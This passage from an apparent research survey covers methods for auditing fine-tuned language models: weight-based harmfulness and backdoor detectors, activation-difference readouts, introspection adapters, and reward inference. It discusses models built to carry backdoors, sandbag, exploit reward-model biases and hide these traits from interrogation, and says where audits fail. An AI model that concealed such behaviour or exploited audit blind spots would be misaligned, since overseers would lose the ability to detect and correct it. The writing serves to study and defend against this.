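When both amounts are positive, setting the derivatives to zero gives two ordinary equations:

$$\gamma_C \langle \mu_C, \mu_C \rangle + \gamma_N \langle \mu_C, \mu_N \rangle = \langle x, \mu_C \rangle$$

$$\gamma_C \langle \mu_C, \mu_N \rangle + \gamma_N \langle \mu_N, \mu_N \rangle = \langle x, \mu_N \rangle$$

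The angle brackets stand for inner products, found by multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For LoRA adapters, TRACE can calculate these from the thin matrices. The score is the harmful prototype's share of the total:

$$s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N}$$

(The full formula adds a tiny constant below the line to prevent division by zero.)

For example, suppose a model has only two weights, with $\mu_C = (4, 0)$ and $\mu_N = (0, 2)$. If the unknown weight change is $(2, 1)$, both amounts are 0.5 and so is the score. Doubling the change to $(4, 2)$ doubles both amounts but leaves the score unchanged, so a longer fine-tune doesn't automatically look more harmful. If the change is $(-1, 2)$, the closest fit would use a negative amount of the harmful prototype. A negative contribution has no sensible meaning, so TRACE sets that amount to zero, which makes the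 score 0.

### How well TRACE worked

Bao and colleagues tested TRACE on four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned 760 versions of these models, each on 100 examples, and varied the share of harmful examples from 0% to 100%. Within each model family, the rank correlation between that share and the TRACE score was between 0.986 and 0.992, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together.

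A larger harmful share also means more harmful prompts, so this result alone could have the same weakness as Paul's. Bao and colleagues therefore trained models in matched pairs, using the same harmful prompts and harmless examples in the same order, with the same seed and settings. The models in each pair differed only in whether they were trained to comply with the harmful prompts or refuse them. As the proportion of harmful prompts rose, the score rose for the models trained to comply, while for those trained to refuse it stayed much lower and generally fell. The AUC for telling the two kinds apart was 0.988.

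This is good evidence that the score depends on the answers and not just on the prompts. However, all the refusals came from eight fixed templates, so the weights may differ partly because the model was trained on a few stock sentences. Bao and colleagues found that answer length explained little of the score, but a test with freely written refusals would be more convincing.

They also ran earlier weights-only methods on the same models:

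| Method | Harmful or harmless SFT (AUC) | Comply or refuse, same prompts (AUC) | Unseen data (AUC) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRACE | 0.911 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| Size of the weight change | 0.709 | 0.744 | 0.704 |
| Spectral statistics from Paul | 0.640 | 0.681 | 0.664 |
| Singular vectors from *Watch the Weights* | 0.586 | 0.566 | 0.661 |

Both spectral methods did worse than measuring the size of the weight change. The comparison favours TRACE, since its reference models were made for this question, while Zhong and Raghunathan designed their method to monitor a running model. Even so, Paul's features fell far below 1.00 once the models varied more, which fits the suspicion that the original adapters were too alike.

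The full version used 16 reference models for each of the three sets, but between four and eight worked nearly as well, depending on the base model. The ordering also held when Bao and colleagues changed the learning rate, the length of training or the rank of the adapters. References made with LoRA still worked on models fine-tuned in full, with correlations of at least 0.916. In a larger test, fine-tunes on 10,000 mixed examples gave correlations of 0.979 for Llama and 0.992 for Qwen.

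Across 300 models, those with higher scores also tended to produce harmful answers more often under attacks designed to extract them, with rank correlations from 0.716 for Mistral to 0.931 for Llama. But every test used SFT, and these prototypes might be a poor fit for weight changes from DPO, RL or several training stages in a row.

### Why the score is not the fraction of harmful data

A rank correlation near 1 doesn't show that a score of 0.3 means 30% of the examples were harmful, because it measures only whether the scores put the models in the right order. If models with 0%, 50% and 100% harmful data scored 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the rank correlation would be perfect, even though the model that scored 0.3 had 50% harmful data.

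Training doesn't mix weight changes in proportion to the data either. In the two-weight example, suppose half the training examples were harmful but had a stronger effect on the weights than the rest, making the weight change $(3, 0.5)$. The amounts would then be 0.75 and 0.25, and the score 0.75. Bao and colleagues found that the weights of models trained on mixed data were some distance from a straight-line blend of the two pure cases, even though the score rose almost linearly. They also found that the range of scores differed between base models and could shift with the training settings. To turn a score into a percentage, an investigator would need calibration models trained on known mixtures, using the same base model and a similar recipe.

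The ratio also leaves out any part of the weight change that the prototypes don't explain. Suppose the example had a third weight, which is zero in both prototypes, and the unknown weight change were $(0.2, 0.1, 10)$. Almost all of this change lies outside the prototypes, but it contains equal small amounts of the two, so the score is still 0.5. An investigator should therefore check the size of the remainder before trusting the score.

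TRACE can find a behaviour that the investigator has thought to include among its references, but may mislead about one they haven't. Bao and colleagues tested it on models trained to give toxic answers only when a trigger appeared. The original TRACE score had an average AUC of 0.232 on these backdoored models, much worse than guessing. Adding a prototype made from backdoored models raised the average to 0.721, with results ranging from 0.563 on OLMo to 0.990 on Qwen.

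### Backdoored adapters

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reports far better results on backdoors. They reason that a backdoor is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, so it should make the weight change unusually concentrated. Their detector calculates five numbers for each of four attention matrices: the largest singular value, the overall size, the largest singular value's share of the total, the entropy, and the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. A linear classifier uses these 20 numbers.

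For each of three model families, the classifier was trained on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters and tested on 50 of each. It classified every test adapter correctly. Size was the least useful kind of feature. The most useful was kurtosis for Llama, entropy for Gemma and the largest value's share for Qwen. A detector trained on one family probably won't work on another without new reference adapters.

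In some cases the weights also showed what the backdoor did. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the top singular vector of one matrix in the Llama adapters and listed the 20 vocabulary tokens it favoured most. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the word the backdoor made the model print was typically near the top of the list. At 1%, the word was usually absent, although the classifier still detected those adapters.

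The test set was narrow, though. It had the same two types of trigger and the same poisoning rates as the training set, and its harmless adapters came from four of the eight datasets the classifier had been trained on. The adapters in the main tests also changed only one layer of the model, whereas Paul's, for example, changed all 28. So the perfect score shows that the classifier can recognise new examples of familiar backdoors among familiar harmless tasks, but not whether it would detect a new kind of backdoor, clear an unusual but harmless adapter, or catch an attacker trying to avoid detection.

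Fifty harmless adapters are also too few to establish a very low false-positive rate. If the true rate were 5%, the detector would still have about an 8% chance of raising no false alarms on 50 adapters. On Bao and colleagues' toxic backdoors, PEFTGuard, another detector that uses only adapter weights, had an average AUC of 0.565 even in a version adapted to backdoors. They did not test the 20-number detector, which might have done better, but PEFTGuard's result is a reason to doubt that backdoors in general are as easy to find as those the 20-number detector was tested on.

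## Training a model to describe what fine-tuning changed

TRACE and the other weights-only detectors can score only behaviours the investigator has already thought of. Some other methods produce a description in words, which could in principle cover behaviours nobody listed in advance. These methods use more than the weights, because they run the unknown model and need its base model, either to compare the two or to make reference models from the base.

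### Turning activation differences into words

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare the two models on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They run both on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens of each passage. The average difference at position $j$ is

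$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_n) \right)$$

where $h_j(x_n)$ is the list of activations at that position in passage $x_n$, and $N$ is 10,000. Averaging removes most of what depends on a particular passage. What remains is a constant shift that fine-tuning added whatever the model was reading.

They translate this shift into words in two main ways. Patchscope inserts the shift into a prompt for repeating a word and records which tokens the model then predicts. Steering adds the shift to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, Patchscope produced tokens such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the same model was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, steering turned the answer into a pitch for high-growth shares.

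Minder and colleagues tried this on 33 test models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty of them had learned false facts from invented documents, and the rest had learned behaviors such as giving bad medical advice or hiding a secret word. An agent built on GPT-5 received the translated differences and could send five prompts to both models. It identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the test models. An agent without the differences did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Finer details were harder to identify. The agent with the differences scored 4 or 5 out of 5 on only 30% of the models, and the agent without them did so on 1%.

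The base model doesn't have to be the exact checkpoint that fine-tuning started from. Some of the test models were fine-tuned from chat models, and the agent did about as well when Minder and colleagues compared them with the version from before chat training instead of with the chat model itself.

### Why these test models are easy to read

Minder and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for ordinary fine-tuning. Every training example for one of their test models was about the same subject, so the model could lower its loss by always favouring that subject. They tested this explanation on three base models by replacing the part of the activations along the shift with the base model's values. Predictions on the fine-tuning text got worse for all three, and predictions on ordinary text improved for two, as one would expect if the shift is a form of overfitting.

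Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. One ordinary document for every ten on the subject weakened it a lot, and with equal amounts of each, the agents' average grades were no higher than 2 out of 5. The mixing sometimes made the model learn the false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace. A company's fine-tune on varied data may therefore reveal far less than these test models did.

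The choice of training recipe also affects other tools, and not always in the same direction. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 small test models with harmless quirks. On a scale where 100% means no readable shift, models trained on invented documents about cake baking scored about 75% to 78%. Another tool, the logit lens, passes activations straight through the model's output matrix. But it revealed the quirk more easily in models that had kept their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Crude fine-tuning can therefore make one tool look better than it is and another look worse.

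### One adapter for many fine-tunes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train the fine-tuned model to answer questions about its own fine-tuning. Their method is called Diff Interpretation Tuning. They first fine-tune many separate copies of a base model, each on a known topic. Then they train a single LoRA adapter which, when added to any of these copies, should make it name its topic. If $M_i$ is the $i$-th copy, $q$ the question "What topic were you trained on?" and $y_i$ the correct answer, the adapter $A$ minimises

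$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t} \log P_{M_i + A}(y_{i,t} \mid q, \, y_{i,<t})$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, and $P$ is the probability the copy gives that token with the adapter attached. A one-token answer adds 2.3 to the loss if the copy gives it a probability of 10%, and 0.11 if the probability is 90%. This training changes only the adapter. Since the question is the same for every copy, the adapter can't learn to link questions with answers and has to use the differences between the copies. The investigator then attaches the trained adapter to an unknown fine-tune of the same base model and asks the question.

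In the first test, each of 4,760 copies brought up its topic only when a message began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. On Qwen3-4B, answers averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when the question was asked without it. Guesses at the topic based on answers to 20 ordinary questions averaged 1.38. The adapter still scored 4.66 on copies whose trigger was an invisible character, which was not used in its training.

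The second test used copies fine-tuned on 100 news stories each. All the stories for one copy expanded on a single headline, which the copy never saw, and a new adapter had to recover that headline. It did well, but neither adapter was any use on the other's task:

| Average score on Qwen3-4B | Hidden topics | News headlines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
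| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Goel and colleagues attribute this weakness to the lack of variety in each adapter's training set. The weakness is serious for an investigator, because an unknown model may have learned something that fits neither question.

The method also failed to recover triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of 100 right on any of the five models. They suggest, while acknowledging that this is partly speculation, that a network may recognise a code without storing it in a readable form, just as a program can check a password against a scrambled version without containing the password. The topic is easier to recover because the network has to produce it. On copies fine-tuned in full, without LoRA, the topic adapter worked well for those made from Gemma3-4B but less well for those made from Qwen3-4B.

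### More behaviours and a larger model

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, kept the same loss but used a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and a more varied set of 682 reference models. These covered eight categories, including backdoors, harmful role-play, habits that rarely appear, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The correct answers were short first-person descriptions, such as a statement that the model adds errors when asked to fix spelling.

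A later training stage used DPO to reduce invented answers. After the first stage, the adapter described reference models it had not trained on, and a language model graded each description from 1 to 10 for accuracy. DPO then raised the likelihood of descriptions graded at least 7 relative to ones graded at least two points lower. Some training pairs contrasted the true description with one of an unrelated behaviour.

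Shenoy and colleagues consider model size the most important of these changes. Among Qwen3 models, an adapter correctly described 37.7% of unseen behaviours at 0.6 billion weights and 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, the figure stayed below 10% at every size. More variety also helped, mainly with familiar kinds of behaviour, where going from one category to seven raised accuracy from 20.5% to 64.4%. On a harder set of models trained in other ways, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off.

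The adapter probably doesn't have to compute much itself. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter across all layers. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model's activations already contain the relevant information and the adapter mainly gets the model to describe it.

### Models trained not to confess

The harder set was *AuditBench*, which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built to compare auditing tools. It has 56 models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B, with four models for each of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattery, opposition to AI regulation, secret loyalty to a country, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. For each behaviour, two models learned it from example conversations and two from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. All the models were then trained not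 to admit their behaviour when questioned, one in each pair with SFT and the other with KTO, a method that trains on separate good and bad examples.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model by chatting with it, usually with one extra tool. It then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any of them matches. The agent audits each model 16 times with each tool. With the introspection adapter from Shenoy and colleagues, it succeeded in 59% of audits.

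The size of the adapter's lead depends on which results it is compared with. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the best rival tool and 44% for the best one that uses the model's internals. But AuditBench reports 58.0% for text completion, in which a helper model writes many openings and the audited model continues them as plain text, without the usual chat format. Its second-best tool scored 53.2%, which matches the adapter paper's figure for the best rival. The most likely explanation is that the adapter paper used earlier results, since Shenoy and colleagues last checked several of their web references in late January 2026 and the AuditBench paper is dated March. Compared with the 58.0% result, the adapter's lead is one percentage point, too small to mean much with 56 models.

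The rival tools also need much less setup. Text completion doesn't require a base model or hundreds of reference models, and neither does the 53.2% tool, which gets the audited model to write the user's side of a conversation. When Sheshadri and colleagues used that tool on the models that favour Anthropic's staff, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 31 of 32 attempts. An adapter makes more sense for someone who has to check many fine-tunes of one base model, since it only has to be trained once.

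Even without the agent, the introspection adapter described the hidden behaviour correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models. This shows that it can find many kinds of behaviour, but an investigator wouldn't know which of a model's many answers was correct. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their models are narrow fine-tunes, so the objection from Minder and colleagues applies too. Auditing a model whose problems came from ordinary training could be harder.

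### False reports

Shenoy and colleagues list a high rate of false reports as a limitation. When a model has none of the behaviours from the training set, the adapter still tends to make it claim some of them. The problem is worst on the base model, where many of the reported behaviours are false claims of this kind.

Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on two sandbagging models that the UK AI Security Institute had built for an earlier study, in which ten detection methods failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter attached, these models claimed to sandbag in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. If one model in ten were a sandbagger, a single claim would therefore raise the probability that a model is sandbagging from 10% to about 19%. The details were also wrong. The models typically said they would fail on some subject unless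 the user gave a password, which was how the sandbagging reference models worked. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless fine-tunes of the same base model for comparison, and they warn that the adapter may be reacting to some other feature that these two models share with its training set.

The choice of reference models can also change how often the adapter reports real problems. Adding a category of harmless role-play to the training set cut correct reports on some AuditBench models from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples biased the adapter toward harmless answers.

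Some reports were correct but incomplete. Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher, from training data that looked either harmless or unreadable. A program that condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses identified the harmful compliance at least once for seven of the nine, but the adapter never mentioned the ciphers. For a model trained to exploit a reward model's biases, the adapter reported 16 of 52 behaviours but not the aim that connected them.

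The adapter also works less well when the problem was already in the base model. Shenoy and colleagues trained new adapters on two AuditBench models, treating these as the base models, without giving the adapters any information about the hidden behaviours. The adapters reported these behaviours 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviours came from later fine-tuning.

### Recovering a whole document

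The descriptions discussed so far are only a sentence or two long. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole skill documents, which use a few hundred to a few thousand words to teach a model a kind of task. Developers increasingly convert these documents into LoRA adapters to save space in the prompt. The researchers scored each recovered document by the share of the original's key instructions it contained, and repeated every test with an adapter for a different skill.

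The first approach was to read the weights directly. A network trained to match adapters with documents chose the right document for all 37 test skills from 237 candidates. Writing a document without candidates to choose from was much harder. A second network learned to convert an adapter's weights into a prompt for a language model, which then wrote the document. This recovered 22.7% of the instructions with the right adapter and 22.5% with the wrong one, so the model was writing what skill documents usually contain.

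To measure how much a method learns from the adapter, they compared the probability it gives to the true document $s$ with the right adapter $\Delta$ and with a wrong one $\Delta'$:

$$G = \frac{1}{|s|} \left[ \log q(s \mid \Delta) - \log q(s \mid \Delta') \right]$$

where $|s|$ is the number of tokens. For the direct reading of weights, $G$ was 0.001. Over a document of 1,000 tokens, that comes to about one bit, the information in a single yes-or-no answer. Just naming one of the 11,000 skills in the training set would take 13.4 bits.

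The weights may still contain the information. A simpler weights-only method looked up the words that each weight change favoured, after subtracting what all the adapters had in common. Of the top 40 words for an adapter, 73% appeared in its own document and 11% in the other adapters' documents. The method that worked best, which resembles Diff Interpretation Tuning, attaches the unknown adapter to its base model and trains a second adapter on top to make the combined model write out the document.

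| Method | Runs the adapter? | Instructions recovered | With the wrong adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network that turns weights into a prompt | no | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Favoured words plus similar instructions from a library | no | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Second adapter, given the same words and instructions | yes | 43.7% | 1.3% |

The adapters in the table are favourable cases because they had stored the text of their documents in training. In practice, more adapters learn only from answers that follow the instructions, not from the instructions themselves. On these adapters, the trained writers recovered 1% to 2% of the instructions, less than they recovered with a wrong adapter. Yet attaching one of these adapters to the base model gave about half the benefit of putting the document in the prompt, so the adapters had still learned much of the skill.

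For these adapters, Swadha and colleagues gave a Claude agent access to the model with and without the adapter, and asked it to write a skill document based on the differences in behaviour. In a text game about household chores, the base model won 25% of games alone and 58% with the agent's document. When the agent studied an adapter for a different task, the model still won 52% with the resulting document. The difference between 52% and 58% was within the margin of error, so a capable agent can work out how to do the chores without studying the relevant adapter.

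The adapter mattered more when nobody could have guessed what it had learned. One adapter had learned arbitrary conventions for writing configuration files for Docker, a program that runs software in containers. The base model exactly reproduced the expected file 21% of the time when given documents based on that adapter, and never when given documents based on a wrong one. Swadha and colleagues also planted pointless habits in two of the game-playing adapters, such as typing "inventory" just before the winning move. The agent's documents stated the right habit in 10 of 12 sessions and never stated the wrong one.

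## Inferring the reward or goal a model was trained on

An accurate list of a model's habits isn't enough to determine what its developer rewarded. For example, a chatbot trained with RL using a reward model (a separate network that scores answers) might start to give long answers. The training reward may have favoured facts, and long answers may have scored well because they contain more of them. A reward of one point per sentence would explain the behaviour equally well, even if it was never used. The chatbot may also have learned a goal, such as getting high scores from reward models by any means, that would show only in situations training didn't cover.

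Most methods recover a reward that explains the behaviour. Connecting it to the actual training, or to a goal, takes further evidence.

### The reward implied by a fine-tuned model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually reward a model for high-scoring answers but penalise it for moving far from the reference model it started from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that this trade-off links every reward to a best possible model. For a prompt $x$, training looks for the answer probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$ that maximise

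$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the reference model's probabilities and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, define a new set of probabilities:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes them add up to 1. Rewriting the first formula in terms of $\pi_r$ turns it into

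$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}$$

The sum in this expression is the KL divergence, a measure of how far $\pi$ is from $\pi_r$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match, so the best model is $\pi_r$ itself. Taking logarithms of the definition of $\pi_r$ then gives the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

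The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when an investigator compares two answers to the same prompt. The rest is the model's implicit reward. Anyone with the weights of both models can calculate it for any answer by running both and summing the per-token differences in log-probability.

For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and fine-tuning raises the probability of answer A from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers that of answer B from 0.2 to 0.1. A's implicit reward is $0.1 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.069, and B's is $0.1 \times \ln 0.5$, or about −0.069. A's implicit reward is therefore about 0.139 higher than B's.

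That figure depends on the value of $\beta$, which the weight file doesn't contain. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one set of experiments, and over that range the difference between A and B would run from 0.069 to 6.9. A developer who doubled both the reward and $\beta$ would be aiming for the same model, so the weights alone don't determine the scale of the reward, although the order of the two answers is the same for any $\beta$.

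A more basic problem is that the formula works for any fine-tuned model. If the reward is defined as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is the model's actual probabilities, the model is automatically the best one for that reward. A model fine-tuned on cake recipes by SFT, with no reward, has an implicit reward that favours cake recipes. A model whose RL run failed also has an implicit reward, which describes the failed result. The formula only restates how fine-tuning changed the model's answers, so it can't show which reward the developer used, or whether there was one.

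The result also depends on the reference model. If a developer ran SFT and then RL, comparing the final model with the base model mixes the effects of both stages. Isolating the RL reward would require the checkpoint from just before RL, which many developers don't publish.

### Why behaviour fits many rewards

Inferring a reward from behaviour is known as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out that many rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. For example, if the reward is always zero, all behaviour is optimal. They suggested picking a reward that makes the observed behaviour much better than the alternatives, but this reward may not be the one behind the behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward remains ambiguous even with perfect information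 about optimal behaviour.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes what remains ambiguous when a reward is inferred from an agent's choices. If the agent always takes the best action, its choices show which action is best but not by how much. If it merely favours better actions, the frequencies of its choices also show the size of the gaps, provided the investigator knows how noisy the choices are. A model trained with the penalty above behaves in the second way, so its probabilities give reward differences once $\beta$ is known.

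Even then, reward can move between earlier and later steps without affecting behaviour. The prompt-only term is a simple case, since adding five points to the reward for every answer to one prompt does not change which answers training favours.

Two reward functions can also lead to the same behaviour if they differ only in how they divide the same average reward among an action's possible results. For example, if half of a model's web searches succeed, a reward of 1 for every search has the same average as a reward of 2 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the search tool breaks, the first still rewards searching, while the second gives nothing for it. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on results in this way, a reward inferred in one setting may be almost unconstrained in another where the same actions have different results. This is a problem for an auditor who wants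 to predict what the model will do in a new setting, but not for someone who only wants to copy its behaviour in the original one.

### Recovering a known toxicity reward

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested inverse reinforcement learning on language models whose reward they knew. They used RLHF to reduce toxicity in two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million weights. The reward came from a toxicity classifier.

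They then tried to recover that reward by contrasting non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the earlier one. Their inferred reward was a single linear layer on top of the base model's internal representation of a text. If $x$ is the score of the non-toxic text minus the score of the toxic one, the basic loss is $-x$ when $x$ is positive and $-2x$ when it is negative, so a gap in scores counts twice as much when the toxic text scores higher.

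The inferred rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. The smaller model's figure may be too high. An appendix reports that its reward correctly classified only 50% of toxic test sentences and 99.2% of non-toxic ones, which is an accuracy of about 75% on the balanced test set.

As a further check, Joselowitz and colleagues trained new models on the inferred rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic text on one benchmark was 12.4% before RLHF, 6.7% after the original RLHF and 6.2% after RLHF with the inferred reward. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The original training had barely changed the larger model on this benchmark, so matching its result is weak evidence that the inferred reward is close to the original.

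Ambiguity also appeared in practice when Joselowitz and colleagues saved the inferred reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of the saved versions classified sentences about equally well but gave very different scores. Some punished toxic text heavily, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits a new model. It is a drawback for an investigator because the results don't show which version is closest to the original reward.

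When IRL was applied to models whose RLHF had failed to reduce toxicity, its accuracy for the smaller model was about 50%, no better than guessing. IRL could recover only what training had achieved, not what the developer had intended.

The biggest limitation is that the investigators already knew what to look for. They chose texts that differed in toxicity, so the method was unlikely to find any other reward. For an unknown model, they advise choosing prompts that capture the property of interest, which helps only if the investigator already suspects what that property is.

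### Larger models and other rewards

Much of the same team then tried to measure the ambiguity. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, replace the single inferred reward with a probability distribution over many. Each candidate reward is a weighted sum of the numbers a model uses to represent a text. For a pair of outputs, the probability that the one from the trained model is better is

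$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha \, \theta \cdot \Delta\phi}}$$

where $\theta$ is the list of weights in the sum, $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two texts' representations, and $\alpha$ is a fixed constant. Bayes' rule then favours values of $\theta$ that predict the pairs well. If the distribution stays wide, many different rewards still fit.

Bou and colleagues added the data in five rounds, and the distribution narrowed each time. When they trained a new model on the reward inferred after one round, it learned to hack the reward, avoiding toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or stopping abruptly. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the original reward. An inferred reward can therefore sort existing texts correctly but misjudge the unusual texts that a new model produces during training.

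The distribution can still narrow around a wrong reward, because it covers only weighted sums of the chosen features and the true reward may not be among them. The method also did worse on a reward for helpfulness, which is harder to define than toxicity. It picked the trained model's answer 72.5% of the time for a model with 1 billion weights and 72.9% for one with 8 billion, compared with 50% for guessing.

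Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, report better results on a wider range of rewards. For each prompt, they take one answer from the RLHF-trained model and four from the model before RLHF, and train a network $R$ to pick out the trained model's answer. The probability it gives to answer $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x, y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x, y_j)}}$$

One method for inferring a model's reward was tested on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models, including ones for helpfulness and safety. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. With GPT-4 as the judge, new models trained on the inferred rewards won between 45.8% and 49.2% of comparisons with the original RLHF models, where 50% would mean no difference.

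These are good results, but they don't resolve the ambiguity. The ideal $R$ for this task is the log ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a prompt-only term, which is the implicit reward without its scale. The tests used RLHF with a KL penalty, the kind of training for which that formula holds. Beigi and colleagues say they don't need the exact training reward, only one that explains how the model changed. Their method needs only samples from the two models, but an investigator with both sets of weights could calculate the log ratio directly.

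A separate reward network can itself be analyzed. Beigi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, to divide each reward score into contributions from these features. One set of features raised the score for padding and needless caveats, and another raised it for stock refusals. Contributions from such features identified reward-hacked answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91. However, the researchers needed roughly 100 to 500 examples of each kind of hacking to identify the features responsible, so the method is poorly suited to kinds that nobody has noticed.

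All of this depends on having the earlier model. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked language models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. They then used a psychological model of politeness to estimate how much weight each language model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be either. They trained eight versions, one for each combination of two starting models, two preference datasets and two training methods. The starting model seemed to affect the estimates more than the dataset or the method did. An investigator who looked only at the finished model could therefore easily mistake values that came from pretraining for effects of the reward.

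### The auditing game

A learned goal is harder to establish than a reward, because the evidence has to come from situations that training didn't cover. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model such a goal and had four human teams investigate it in an auditing game. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model came to exploit flaws in reward models and hide that it did so.

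Marks and colleagues first trained the original model on invented documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, then used SFT and RL to make it act on the biases and conceal its aim. Some unusual prompts still got the model to reveal information about the biases. It did so in 1.2% of samples when writing the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when continuing a text about "the assistant" in the third person. The audit also used a sparse autoencoder, trained on the invented documents, to study the model's internals. Methods developed during the auditing game later informed audits of production models.

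Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. They used the same invented documents but replaced the SFT and RL stage with DPO. For each prompt, they generated several answers, counted how many relevant biases each exploited, and trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest. The biases included adding chocolate to recipes, recommending films and writing numbers with needless decimal places. A final round of DPO trained the model not to admit that it exploited these biases.

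The DPO data left out five biases that the model had read about in the documents. DPO never rewarded the model for acting on these biases, but the model exploited them more often afterwards. This is good evidence of a general tendency to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly. Separate habits, one for each rewarded bias, would explain the model's behaviour on the rewarded biases just as well, but they wouldn't predict the increase on the other five. Whether to call the general tendency a goal is partly a matter of definition. A version trained with SFT on high-scoring answers generalised less well, so two models can share many habits and still differ in the general tendency behind them.

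The investigators knew which five biases to test because they had chosen them. Someone with only the weights would have to guess the goal first and then find a situation where a model with that goal would behave distinctively.

Questioning the finished model was little help. An automated interrogator based on Claude almost never got it to mention the biases, even when the interrogator already knew about them. The two kinds of unusual prompt that had worked on the original model also failed almost completely.

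Examining the model's internal activations was more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues used an existing sparse autoencoder for Llama and examined the 20 features most active at the start of the model's replies. One feature was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the invented documents, which suggests that the model had linked the two. But in the original Llama, this feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology, and only sometimes to text about machine learning. The researchers found the feature using prompts from the model's own training data, and they are unsure whether it would have led an auditing team to the hidden goal.

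With the introspection adapter from Shenoy and colleagues, this replication's answers revealed 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter, but never the aim behind them. One of the 16 was a bias that the DPO data had left out. The adapter may have missed the aim partly because each of its training examples paired a model with a single behaviour, so it was never trained to name an aim behind many. An auditor who read all 16 might guess the aim, but behaviours such as putting chocolate in recipes or giving extra decimal places don't suggest it on their own.

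## Reconstructing individual training examples from the weights

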